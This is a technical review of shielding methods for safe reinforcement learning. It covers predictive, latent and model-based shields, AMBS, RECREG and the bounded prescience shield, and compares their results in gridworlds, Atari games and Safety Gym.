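Dyna-Q is an older algorithm that keeps a table of each action's value in each state and replays the transitions it has stored as simulated experience. The new shield checks whether the agent's preferred route is safe for the next N steps. If it isn't, the shield copies the nearby part of the table and updates the copy using simulated moves, replacing every unsafe move with a safe one. The agent then picks an action from the updated copy, and the safety controller checks that action once more before the agent moves.

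Jin and colleagues trained an agent in each of two small gridworlds and then changed the layout. In the first, new obstacles blocked the best route. In the second, a gate that had been open stayed closed until the third time step. The table gives the length of the agent's path compared with the shortest safe path, averaged over several starting cells. A dash means the agent never reached the goal.

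| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q without a shield | – | – |
| Dyna-Q retrained in the changed grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |
| Shield that replaces unsafe moves with "stop" | – | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | – | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |

The unshielded agent followed its old route into the obstacle or the gate. The safety controller prevents the shielded agents from colliding, so these results measure only how much the shield reduces performance. With the simple shield, the agent stopped in front of the new obstacles and stayed there. It was optimal at the gate only because waiting was the right choice there. The predictive shield found a way around the obstacles without retraining by looking just one step further ahead. Increasing N from 1 to 2 shortened the path slightly and raised the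 computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds in that grid.

If the learned model is wrong in this method, the agent takes a detour or goes in circles, but it doesn't crash. Jin and colleagues argue that the shield's choices become optimal if the model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable state, the learning settings are suitable and nothing in the environment moves. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on any of these conditions, but it does require a correct safety controller, which the other methods try to learn.

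Moving obstacles make such a controller hard to supply. If an obstacle can move one cell per step and the controller has to allow for every possible move, the obstacle could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, and the grids in these experiments have only 36 or 49 cells.

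## Looking ahead in a neural world model: visual gridworld and Cliff Driver

An agent that sees only camera images has no list of states from which to compute a shield. A neural world model can replace that list. It compresses each image into a short vector of numbers and predicts how each action will change the vector. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) built a shield on such a model and called the method latent shielding, because the shield looks ahead in the network's compressed, or latent, state. The method needs only a safety label at each time step, so the designer doesn't have to describe the environment's rules.

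### How latent shielding decides

He et al. started from Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model from its experience and trains its policy on futures sampled from that model. They added an output that predicts whether a latent state is unsafe. At every step, the shield works as follows.

1. Encode the current image, together with a memory of earlier images and actions, as a latent state.
2. Sample N futures of H steps each from the world model. Each future begins with the action the agent has proposed. The agent's own policy chooses the later actions, and a little random noise can be added to cover more possibilities.
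3. Count the futures in which the model predicts at least one unsafe state.
4. Override the action if the share of such futures is above a threshold.

To replace an action, the shield checks the other actions until it finds one with a safe future. If there is none, it picks an action at random. During training, the agent also receives a negative reward whenever it breaks the rule or the shield overrides it.

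### The visual gridworld

In the visual gridworld, the agent sees a 64 × 64 colour image of a grid. It can move in four directions or stand still, and it has to reach black target squares without entering red ones. It gains 100 points for reaching a target and loses 40 for entering a red square. It also loses 10 points for standing still and 1 for any other move. An episode lasts 500 steps. One version uses the same grid in every episode, and the other generates new grids.

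Moves in the visual gridworld are deterministic, so the shield looks only two steps ahead. Reading the image correctly is harder, especially in a grid the agent has never seen.

He and colleagues trained four kinds of agent, each with five random seeds. Three were Dreamer agents: one with the latent shield, one without a shield, and one with a shield that looks ahead in the simulator itself. The fourth used CPO, the constrained-training method.

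| Grid | Measure | Latent shield | No shield | Simulator-based shield | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Test reward | 15,067 | 13,148 | 12,468 | −2,925 |
| Fixed | Test violations per episode | 0.30 | 2.25 | 0 | 13.43 |
| Fixed | Training violations | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 | 16,455 |
| Generated | Test reward | 8,084 | 6,825 | 1,938 | −1,588 |
| Generated | Test violations per episode | 4.50 | 33.7 | 0 | 19.60 |
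| Generated | Training violations | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 | 18,705 |

In the fixed grid, the latent shield reduced training violations by 45%, and its agent earned the most reward. That agent scored 1,900 points more than the unshielded agent. Entering fewer red squares accounts for only about 80 of those points, and the rest corresponds to roughly 18 more targets per episode.

In the generated grids, the shield barely helped during training. The shielded agent committed 14,018 violations, about 1,300 (8%) fewer than the unshielded agent, whose total had a standard deviation of 4,686 across training runs. After training, the shield helped much more, and the agent committed 4.5 violations per episode with it, compared with 33.7 without it. At 4.5 per episode, 14,018 violations would take more than 3,000 episodes, so most of them probably happened earlier, when the model was still poor at recognizing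 danger in unfamiliar grids.

The shielded agent earned more reward in the generated grids almost entirely because it incurred fewer penalties for entering red squares. It entered 29 fewer per episode than the unshielded agent, which accounts for about 1,170 of the 1,260 extra points. Both agents reached about the same number of targets.

The simulator-based shield prevented every violation, but its agent earned less than the other two Dreamer agents. He and colleagues had each agent's world model predict a sequence of ten images, and the latent-shield agent's model did best. They suggest that the agent with the simulator-based shield had trouble representing red squares because it never entered one. This might also explain its low reward. Dreamer trains its policy on futures sampled from the world model, so the policy may learn little about avoiding red squares if the model was trained without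 any visits to them. The policy would then keep proposing moves that the shield has to block.

Like the shields from learned automata, a shield that uses a learned neural world model can prevent violations only after the agent has committed some. He et al. accept these early violations as necessary unless the model can be trained beforehand.

CPO did far worse in the table, but it trained for twice as many steps. If its violations were spread evenly over training, it would have had about 8,200 in the fixed grid over the same number of steps as the other agents, 3.6 times as many as the unshielded agent. In the generated grids, the same adjustment gives about 9,400, fewer than the agent with the latent shield had.

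CPO also never learned the task. Its average score of −2,925 in the fixed grid is possible only if the agent stood still for at least 200 of the 500 steps. CPO also exceeded its cost limit of 5 in both grids. These results therefore provide little evidence about how a latent shield would compare with constrained training that works.

The comparison with the unshielded Dreamer agent is closer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of overriding actions. The shielded agent also received the extra negative rewards, and its world model learned from safety labels. He and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so some of the improvement may come from a more cautious policy rather than from the overrides.

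### Cliff Driver

In Cliff Driver, the agent observes a car's speed and its distance from the edge of a cliff, rather than images, and chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. The road is 10 units long and an episode lasts 20 steps. The agent earns more reward per step the closer the car is to the edge, and loses 5 points per step if the car has gone over.

At each step, the controls may stick and make the car repeat its previous action. He et al. tested sticking probabilities of 10% and 50%. Because a car needs time to brake, the shield looks six steps ahead.

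| Sticking probability | Measure | Latent shield | No shield | Simulator-based shield | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Test reward | 8.57 | 10.76 | 10.50 | 7.56 |
| 10% | Test violations per episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 |
| 10% | Training violations | 58.2 | 90.0 | 24.0 | 973 |
| 50% | Test reward | 8.10 | 6.63 | 7.10 | 6.44 |
| 50% | Test violations per episode | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
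| 50% | Training violations | 91.8 | 157.6 | 80.4 | 3,126 |

The latent shield reduced training violations by 35% when the controls rarely stuck and by 42% when they often did. The simulator-based shield prevented more violations but could not prevent all of them, because it can't predict when the controls will stick.

At a sticking probability of 10%, the latent shield made no difference to test violations. The unshielded agent had also learned to stay on the road, and it earned about 25% more reward. At 50%, however, the shielded agent had the highest reward and the fewest test violations.

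In that setting, the latent shield allowed slightly fewer violations per episode than the simulator-based shield, 0.18 against 0.22. He and colleagues suggest that the learned model may capture the randomness better. They find the result impressive because the simulator-based shield sampled 1,024 futures at every step. The simulator-based shield was also limited to four fixed levels of acceleration, while the latent shield could use any level.

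CPO trained five times longer than the other agents here. Dividing its training violations by five gives about 195 and 625, still two and four times as many as without a shield. Violations are counted in time steps, and a car that has gone over the edge can evidently add several in one episode, since CPO averaged 3.4 per episode.

The latent shield bases each decision on very few samples. For Cliff Driver, He and colleagues list ten futures per decision and a threshold of 15%, although they mention 20 futures in their discussion. With ten futures, the shield overrides an action if at least two of them are unsafe. Even with a perfect world model, it would allow an action with a 30% risk about 15% of the time and override an action with a 10% risk about 26% of the time.

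### Switching the shield on gradually

At the start of training, the world model is close to random. If it labels every state as unsafe, the shield blocks every action the agent proposes. As with an overly strict robust shield, the agent then can't collect the data that would correct the model.

He et al. therefore introduced the shield in stages. In the visual gridworld, they left it off for the first ten episodes, then used it in every third episode, in every second one after 20 episodes, and in all of them from episode 30 onwards. They also describe lowering the risk threshold from 50% to 12.5% during training, although their list of settings gives a constant 15%. In Cliff Driver, they switched the shield on after 60 episodes, 50 of which consisted of random actions.

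To test the schedule, He and colleagues trained five agents with it and five without it in the fixed grid. Over the first 100 episodes, both groups began with about the same reward, but the agents with the schedule then consistently earned more. However, the researchers compared only reward. With the schedule, the shield was off in about 22 of the first 30 episodes and couldn't prevent violations in them. The experiment doesn't show how many additional violations the agents committed in exchange for faster learning.

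### What AMBS added

Two later papers by Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) adapted latent shielding to Atari games. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* introduced the new components. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* then named the general method AMBS and developed its theory.

The first addition is a learned backup policy. When the latent shield rejects an action, it searches through other actions, whereas AMBS switches to a second policy, trained inside the world model to minimize predicted cost and ignore reward. If a good backup policy already exists, such as braking a car, the designer can use that instead.

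AMBS also looks further ahead. A world model's errors accumulate with every predicted step, so AMBS samples only 15 steps. Two more networks, called safety critics, estimate the cost the agent's policy would incur after those steps. AMBS uses the lower of the two estimates because such networks tend to overestimate, which would make the shield too cautious. In the Atari experiments, the critics extend the look-ahead horizon to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.

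Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot near a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid. A robot that looks two squares ahead steps onto the belt because the acid is more than two squares away, and then can't get off. A critic can learn that the belt itself is dangerous, so the robot avoids it without looking further ahead.

The critics are less reliable when a violation is likely but not certain, because they estimate the average cost. AMBS assigns a cost of 10 to a violation and counts a future as unsafe if its estimated cost reaches about 9.2. If there is an 80% chance of a violation soon after the last sampled step, an accurate critic estimates a cost of about 8, so AMBS still counts the future as safe.

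AMBS uses neither the gradual schedule nor the negative reward for overridden actions. This may work because an overcautious early shield hands control to a backup policy that is also untrained, so the agent still explores. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, and suggest starting with offline or expert data. They later restored a penalty in experiments with simulated robots because they suspected that the agent's policy and the shield were competing for control (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*).

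### The sampling test in numbers

For Atari, AMBS samples 512 futures before each action. The tolerated risk of a violation within the look-ahead horizon is 0.1, and the shield adds a margin of 0.09 for errors in the estimate. It accepts an action only if the share of safe futures is at least

1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99

Since 99% of 512 is 506.9, at least 507 futures have to be safe. The shield therefore allows at most five unsafe ones.

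This makes the shield much stricter than a 10% risk level suggests. If the world model is exact, the shield overrides an action with a 1% risk about 40% of the time, and one with a 2% risk about 94% of the time. Goodall and Belardinelli note that a large margin can make the agent overly conservative, but they prefer this to letting unsafe actions through.

The margin has to cover both sampling error and errors in the model. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli give the required number of samples as

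m ≥ (2 / ε²) · ln(2 / δ)

where ε is the margin and δ is the probability that the estimate is off by more than ε. With m = 512 and ε = 0.09, δ is about 0.25, so the bound gives only 75% confidence. Reaching 99% would take about 1,310 samples. Their appendix gives a failure probability of 1% for the same 512 samples, citing a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety. Simply leaving out underestimates in the formula above would raise the confidence to 87%.

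These bounds hold for any distribution, so they are pessimistic about sampling error. With an exact model, an action with a 10% risk would almost never produce five or fewer unsafe futures out of 512. The guarantee's condition on the model is a greater weakness than sampling error.

### How accurate the model has to be

The bound requires the world model's error at each step to be at most the margin divided by the horizon, which is 0.09 / 30 = 0.003. This error is the largest difference between any next-step event's probability under the model and its probability in the real environment. The limit has to hold in every state, although Goodall and Belardinelli point out that in practice it may be enough for it to hold in the states relevant to safety.

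Even a limit of 0.003 on the error per step is too loose for the proof, which reserves only 0.045, half of the margin, for model errors. Suppose the real probability of a violation is 0.3% at every step and the model puts it at zero. The model meets the condition, but the real risk over 30 steps is 1 − 0.997³⁰, or 8.6%. Errors of this size can make an action with a real risk of 10% appear to have a risk of 1.5%, and the action would then pass the test more than one time in five. The 2024 paper has a stricter condition, which with the Atari settings limits the error to 0.0015 per step. Over 30 steps, that adds up to exactly half the margin.

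Goodall and Belardinelli also calculated how much data is enough to meet the condition when the model is a table of counts. In a gridworld with four possible next states and a policy that always chooses the same action in a given state, about nine million visits to each state are enough for an error of 0.003 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer visits may also be enough, but the Atari agents trained for only ten million steps in total.

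No comparable figure exists for a neural world model. Goodall and Belardinelli justify using one, Dreamer, by its training objective, which reduces the difference between the latent state predicted before an image arrives and the one inferred afterwards. They proved that this difference limits the error about the real state, provided that the latent state keeps all the relevant information from the past. However, training reduces the difference on average over the recorded data, so it may remain large in rare states. They call the assumption "quite strong" and write that it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently.

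### Whose future the shield samples

AMBS samples futures in which the agent's own policy stays in control. In Cliff Driver, it would count a future as unsafe if that policy brakes too late, even if the backup policy could still stop the car. This can lead to unnecessary overrides.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) changes this part of the method. Its shield samples the proposed action and then lets the backup policy choose all later ones. It therefore overrides an action only when the backup policy would probably fail to recover from it. While the backup policy is poor, the shield blocks actions from which a better one could recover, and it becomes more permissive as the policy improves.

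RECREG can also limit the risk over a whole run. AMBS repeats the same test at every step, so it has the same weakness as the shield in the four-step example. RECREG can give each step its own risk threshold, and the total risk stays within the permitted limit if the thresholds add up to no more than that limit. The proof assumes that the shield's assessment is correct at every step and that the backup policy is safe enough from the start.

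Such small thresholds are difficult to check by sampling. If a total risk of 5% is divided evenly over 1,000 steps, each step is allowed a risk of 0.005%. One unsafe future among 512 gives an estimate of 0.2%, about 40 times as much. Goodall and Belardinelli say that dividing the risk evenly is typically too conservative. A designer can choose a looser threshold by hand, but this gives up the guarantee for the whole run.

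### Predictions outside the training data

Both methods still rely on the world model's predictions, which can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a robot about to fail in a way that the training data did not cover. The world model predicts that the robot will suddenly jump to a safe position. A shield that counts unsafe predicted futures would not detect the danger, and drawing more samples from the same model wouldn't help.

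One remedy is to measure the model's errors while the robot is running. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares predictions with what happens to estimate how far off the model may be, then checks the worst future within that range of error. This filter was safer than existing methods in simulation and on real hardware. It works like the robust shields for gridworlds, but calculates its ranges from recent prediction errors instead of transition counts.

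## Atari games with safety labels

Games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, are a harder test for a learned model than a small grid or a straight road. The console's 128 bytes of memory can take 2¹⁰²⁴ different values, too many to list the risk of each in a table. The agent sees only the screen and has up to 18 actions. Researchers run the games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a program that passes the agent's actions to an emulator of the console and reads out the screen, the score and the number of lives. ALE provides no measure of safety other than the number of lives.

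### Writing the safety rules

Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 safety properties for 30 games. Each property marks certain states of a game as unsafe. They found the console's memory too hard to interpret even for simple rules, so they took their labels from other sources:

- The life counter. A state is unsafe if the counter has just dropped.
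- The score. In Boxing, the player loses points only when the opponent lands a hit, so the label adds up the losses and reports a knockout at 100.
- The pixels on the screen. In Assault, the player loses a life if the gun overheats, exactly as when an enemy laser hits. Neither lives nor score can separate the two events, so the labelling program has to examine the image.

The pixel labels took the most work, and Giacobbe and Kroening consider them the most prone to mistakes. Such mistakes are hard to notice in a test of a learned shield because the shield learns from the same labels that the experimenters use to count violations. If the labelling program misses a hazard, the shield doesn't learn to avoid it, and the experimenters don't count it as a violation.

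The properties differ greatly in difficulty. One marks every throw in Bowling that isn't a strike as unsafe, which is closer to demanding perfect play than to setting a safety rule. Giacobbe and Kroening call their choice of properties "highly subjective" and single out two groups that a competent agent should satisfy.

A property is shallow if the agent can always avoid a violation by acting differently in the ten frames before it. Avoiding overheating in Assault is shallow because the player can stop firing just before the heat bar fills. A property is minimal if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10% of a human reference score. Hitting at least one pin in Bowling is minimal but not shallow, because the player throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses.

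### What agents trained for score do

Giacobbe and Kroening tested seven pre-trained agents from five well-known algorithms. The agents had learned to maximize the score without ever receiving safety labels. Each game began with a varying number of idle frames, which gave 30 different starts. Everything after the start was deterministic, so 30 runs covered every possible game. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe.

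Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 (24%) passed. All seven agents violated 24 of the 43 properties, including the one about overheating in Assault. Only four properties held for every agent, and three of those were minimal. This is expected when agents are trained for score, because a bowling agent that misses every pin earns nothing, while an Assault agent can occasionally overheat its gun and still score well.

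Most combinations had either 30 safe runs or none. One unsafe frame in up to five minutes of play is enough to fail a run, so an agent with no safe runs may still have behaved safely most of the time, but its failures did not depend on an unlucky start. Two implementations of the same algorithm, DQN, also differed noticeably in safety.

The analysis is exhaustive only for this kind of randomness. ALE can also make actions "sticky", so the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one. There are then far too many possible games to check one by one.

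### Searching ahead in the emulator

Giacobbe and Kroening built a bounded prescience shield to repair these agents without retraining them. The shield tries out actions in the emulator before the agent plays them, with a look-ahead horizon of five steps.

1. Simulate the next five steps with the agent's own choices.
2. If none of the resulting states is unsafe, play the agent's action.
3. Otherwise, go back and search other sequences of actions. Among the actions that can begin a safe sequence, play the one the agent rates highest.
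4. If no safe sequence exists, play the agent's original action.

In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the shield blocks "up" when that move would lead into a car.

With 18 actions, there are about 1.9 million possible five-step sequences and 3.6 trillion ten-step sequences. The shield usually needs to check far fewer, because it tries the agent's own plan first and stores unsafe sequences from earlier steps. Even so, Giacobbe and Kroening found that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the horizon.

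With the shield, both the DQN and IQN agents satisfied all the shallow properties. A horizon of three steps was enough for the simplest ones. The shield also fixed violations of some harder properties that the agents had satisfied in most runs without it. However, DQN still violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and IQN still violated 21. In Bowling, for example, the shield would detect a miss only five steps before it happens, long after the ball has left the player's hand.

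The bounded prescience shield uses the game itself as its model, so model errors can't explain its remaining failures. A shield that searched a perfect learned copy of the game in the same way would fail in the same places. To do better, a learned shield has to look further ahead. AMBS looks 30 steps ahead. Each step lasts four frames in its Atari experiments, so this covers 120 frames, which is still fewer than Bowling requires.

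No experiment compares the two shields directly. Goodall and Belardinelli considered the emulator search too slow to use throughout training.

### AMBS on five games

Goodall and Belardinelli built safety rules for five games from the labels of Giacobbe and Kroening.

| Game | Task | A violation occurs when |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | Shoot alien ships | a laser hits the player or the gun overheats |
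| Double Dunk | Play basketball | a player steps out of bounds or shoots before clearing the ball |
| Enduro | Overtake other cars | the player's car hits another car |
| Kung-Fu Master | Fight a series of opponents | the player loses energy or a life |
| Seaquest | Rescue divers and shoot sharks and submarines | the player's submarine surfaces without a diver, takes a hit or runs out of oxygen |

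AMBS was built on DreamerV3, a later version of the Dreamer agent, and handed control to its backup policy whenever too many sampled futures looked unsafe. Goodall and Belardinelli compared it with plain DreamerV3, which received no safety labels, and with a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3. They also trained IQN and Rainbow, which learn without a world model. They trained each agent only once per game, for ten million steps, with a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action.

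The table shows the best episode's score and the total number of training violations. A dash means the agent failed to converge.

| Game | Measure | AMBS | DreamerV3 | Lagrangian DreamerV3 | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Best score | 44,467 | 14,738 | 19,832 | 9,959 | 9,632 |
| Assault | Violations | 12,638 | 18,745 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | Best score | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | – |
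| Double Dunk | Violations | 66,248 | 877,499 | 359,018 | 188,363 | – |
| Enduro | Best score | 2,367 | 2,369 | 2,365 | 2,375 | 2,383 |
| Enduro | Violations | 132,147 | 167,933 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | Best score | 117,200 | 97,000 | 97,200 | 51,600 | 59,500 |
| Kung-Fu Master | Violations | 10,936 | 427,476 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | Best score | 145,550 | 4,860 | 1,940 | 34,150 | 1,900 |
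| Seaquest | Violations | 40,147 | 73,641 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

AMBS had fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in all five games, with reductions ranging from 21% in Enduro to 97% in Kung-Fu Master. The Lagrangian agent had a third more violations than AMBS in Assault and 52 times as many in Kung-Fu Master, where it committed one every 18 steps and AMBS committed one every 914.

Violations fell most in Double Dunk and Kung-Fu Master, where plain DreamerV3 broke the rule most often. In Kung-Fu Master, a player can lose some energy and go on scoring, so an agent that learns only from the score has little reason to avoid every blow. In Assault, the player loses a life with each violation, and plain DreamerV3 had already learned to limit violations to one in about 530 steps, so a shield had fewer to prevent.

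In Enduro, unshielded Rainbow and IQN agents committed fewer violations than AMBS. Goodall and Belardinelli were not certain why but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to the game. AMBS reduced DreamerV3's crashes, but a shielded agent can still crash more often than an unshielded one that drives better.

Despite its safety constraint, the Lagrangian agent had more violations than plain DreamerV3 in Enduro and Kung-Fu Master. It used default settings from a robot benchmark, so these figures are weak evidence against constrained training in general. With one run per agent, the smaller differences in Assault and Enduro may be due to chance, but those in Kung-Fu Master and Double Dunk are probably too large for that.

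AMBS is supposed to tolerate a 10% chance of a violation within 30 steps. In Kung-Fu Master, it averaged 0.03 violations per 30 steps, so at most 3% of such stretches contained one. In Assault, it averaged 0.04, but plain DreamerV3 also stayed below 0.1, at 0.06. In Enduro, AMBS averaged 0.4, which is consistent with a 10% risk only if the violations came in clusters of about four. These averages include the start of training, when neither the world model nor the backup policy was reliable.

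### Seaquest with five training runs

The most striking score in the table, 145,550 in Seaquest, comes from one episode of one training run. In their 2026 RECREG experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli used Seaquest again, with five runs per method, and reported the return instead of the best score.

They tested two safety rules separately. The first is much like the rule from 2023. The second requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps, about two seconds, of picking up a diver. A single image doesn't show when the submarine picked up the diver, but DreamerV3's world model keeps a memory of earlier images, so it can learn to predict violations of this rule without a timer in its input.

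The table gives averages with standard errors. "Surfacing with divers" refers to the first rule, which also forbids hits and running out of oxygen, and "time limit" refers to the second.

| Method | Return, surfacing with divers | Violation rate, surfacing with divers | Return, time limit | Violation rate, time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2,440 ± 400 | 0.053% ± 0.007% | 2,440 ± 400 | 0.179% ± 0.058% |
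| AMBS | 2,350 ± 340 | 0.042% ± 0.002% | 2,480 ± 483 | 0.020% ± 0.008% |
| RECREG | 3,140 ± 326 | 0.044% ± 0.002% | 2,700 ± 364 | 0.025% ± 0.007% |
| Lagrangian DreamerV3 | 706 ± 162 | 0.098% ± 0.014% | 580 ± 54 | 0.019% ± 0.009% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 506 ± 8 | 0.256% ± 0.005% | 80 ± 11 | 0.168% ± 0.022% |
| CPO | 543 ± 47 | 0.239% ± 0.020% | 342 ± 17 | 0.220% ± 0.045% |

Under the first rule, AMBS had a violation rate 21% lower than plain DreamerV3, a difference that could be due to chance. Its return was about the same, so these runs don't show the very large score advantage seen in 2023. Under the time limit, its violation rate was 89% lower, and its return was again no worse.

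RECREG had the highest return under both rules, though its lead over AMBS could be due to chance. Its violation rates were slightly higher than AMBS's. RECREG's guarantee for a whole run doesn't apply in this experiment, because Goodall and Belardinelli allowed a 1% risk at each of up to 27,000 steps. Both shields roughly doubled training time.

The Lagrangian version of DreamerV3 matched the shields' violation rate under the time limit, but its return was less than a quarter of plain DreamerV3's. Under the first rule, its return was also low, and its violation rate was almost twice that of plain DreamerV3. Lagrangian PPO and CPO, which learn without a world model, did even worse on almost every measure.

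AMBS violated the Seaquest rule in 0.40% of steps in 2023, nearly ten times the rate in these later runs. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the rule. The older version counts every step at the surface without a diver, while the newer one seems to apply only after the submarine first dives. Violation rates are therefore comparable only within each experiment.

No other group appears to have repeated the five-game comparison. The evidence for AMBS on Double Dunk, Enduro and Kung-Fu Master is still one run per game from 2023.

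### A hand-written model that repairs itself

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a newer shield for Seaquest. A program computes the shield from an engineer's description of only the submarine's oxygen and depth, without learning a world model. GR(1) is a type of formal specification that lists assumptions about the environment and what the system must achieve if they hold. Here, one assumption is that oxygen falls by one unit per step.

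The experimenters then changed the game so that oxygen ran out faster and at varying rates. When the original assumption fails, the shield replaces it with a weaker one that allows either rate. Under the faster rate, the submarine is no longer guaranteed to reach divers at certain depths and return in time. The repaired shield drops the requirement to reach those divers but keeps the rule about oxygen.

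A small hand-written model is enough for the oxygen hazard, even though nobody has a usable model of the whole game. AMBS can also learn from labels to avoid sharks and enemy submarines, but it has no comparable guarantee about oxygen. The repair is much more limited than learning a model, because the engineer has already specified which quantities matter.

### Do safer agents score higher?

AMBS had the best or nearly the best score in all five games. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is probably because reward and safety are "suitably aligned" in these games, and add that they might not always be. If they are right, the results would be weak evidence of how AMBS performs on tasks where acting safely earns less reward.

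Across the agents and properties that Giacobbe and Kroening tested, the share of safe runs rose with reward, with a correlation of 0.69. But skilled agents may be better at both surviving and scoring. Adding a shield to an existing agent is a better test of whether safety raises reward, because it changes the agent's safety without changing its skill. The shield increased their agents' reward only marginally, which they think helps explain why training for score doesn't remove the violations. However, the shield mostly fixed violations of shallow properties, so the result doesn't show how much an agent would gain by avoiding every lost life.

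The five-game comparison supports the explanation in Assault and, more loosely, in Seaquest, where the agents with higher scores generally had fewer violations. It doesn't support it in Double Dunk, where four agents tied for the best score but had between 66,248 and 877,499 violations. In Kung-Fu Master, IQN had the lowest score but fewer violations than every agent except AMBS. Playing safely may not have lowered these agents' scores, but they could also score well without it.

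Some of the higher scores may come from the extra information in the safety labels rather than from safe play. The agents didn't receive the life counter, but AMBS received safety labels that marked when the agent had been hit by a laser or had lost a life. The Lagrangian agent received the same labels but scored lower than plain DreamerV3 in Seaquest, so the labels alone are not enough to raise scores.

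An earlier experiment provides a counterexample. Goodall and Belardinelli had first tested their shield on DreamerV2, again with one training run per agent and game. In Assault, the shield reduced violations by 27%, from 11,726 to 8,579, and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In Seaquest, it reduced violations by 69%, from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040.

The Seaquest rule in that experiment was stricter. Even with a diver on board, the submarine could surface only if it was low on oxygen or carrying six divers. Goodall and Belardinelli included this condition because surfacing too early makes the game unnecessarily hard. The best score still fell, but a single best episode is too noisy a measure to establish that the rule was the cause.

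The time limit in the RECREG experiments tests more directly whether AMBS kept its return only because safety and score went together. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the first rule as closely aligned with ideal play, which is why plain DreamerV3 rarely broke it. The time limit fits good play less well, because a player earns a bonus for surfacing with six divers and two seconds leave little time to collect them. If AMBS had depended on safety and score going together, its return should have dropped under the time limit, but it stayed the same. Agents with returns of around 2,400 may seldom collect six divers anyway, in which case the limit had little effect on their return. A stronger player, for whom the bonus matters, might lose much more.

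## Safety Gym: a model-based shield against a Lagrangian method

In Safety Gym, the shortest way to a goal often leads through a hazard, so an agent can earn reward faster by breaking the safety rule. Goodall and Belardinelli write that the original AMBS implicitly assumed that the highest-reward policy was also safe, and that this is not true in Safety Gym. When they tried AMBS there in 2024, the shield alone was not enough, and they had to change how the agent learns.

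The Safety Gym experiments compared AMBS with a Lagrangian version of the same DreamerV3 agent. The Lagrangian agent used settings meant for Safety Gym, so constrained training had a better chance of doing well than in the earlier Atari experiments, where the settings came from a robot benchmark.

### Robots, goals and hazards

OpenAI released Safety Gym to measure whether agents respect safety constraints while they learn. Each environment combines a robot, a task and a level of difficulty in a physics simulator (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

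The Point robot moves on a flat plane, with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. The Car robot has two independently driven wheels that it has to coordinate even to drive straight. The Doggo robot walks on four legs. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals.

In the goal task, the robot has to drive into a green circle. The circle then moves to a random new position, while everything else stays in place. The robot earns 1 point for each goal and a bonus for moving towards it. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a new random layout, so the robot can't memorize a safe route.

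Hazards are circles on the ground that don't block the robot, but every step inside one has a cost of 1. Vases are small, fragile blocks that the robot must not touch or move. The cost of a step is 1 even if the robot breaks several rules at once.

Level 0 contains nothing unsafe. In the goal task, level 1 adds hazards and a single vase, which the robot may hit without a penalty. Level 2 has more hazards and vases, and hitting a vase counts as a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli used three of these environments.

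| Environment | Robot | What the robot must avoid | Training frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Point | Hazards | 1 million |
| PointGoal2 | Point | Hazards and vases, in a larger and more crowded area | 1.5 million |
| CarGoal1 | Car | Hazards | 1 million |

In the first experiments on Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found a steep trade-off between reward and safety. On average across all 18 environments with safety rules, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty ended with 24% of ordinary PPO's return, and its cost per step during training was also about a quarter of PPO's. CPO kept 78% of the return but exceeded the cost limit in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues thought model-based agents were particularly promising, because an agent without a model or a store of past data has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them.

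Their robots used simulated lidar, which always shows the direction of the goal. Goodall and Belardinelli gave their agents 64 × 64 colour images instead, so a robot may have to turn around to find the goal.

### Why the shield alone failed

Suppose a hazard lies between the robot and its goal. The agent's policy proposes driving straight ahead. The shield predicts that the robot will enter the hazard and hands control to the backup policy, which brakes. Once the robot has slowed, the shield may classify its state as safe and return control to the agent, which again proposes driving straight ahead. The robot can stay near the edge of the hazard indefinitely without going around it.

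Goodall and Belardinelli describe this as a fight for control between the two policies. They suspect it explains why the returns of plain AMBS varied so widely in Safety Gym, but they did not test this directly, for instance by counting how often control switched between them.

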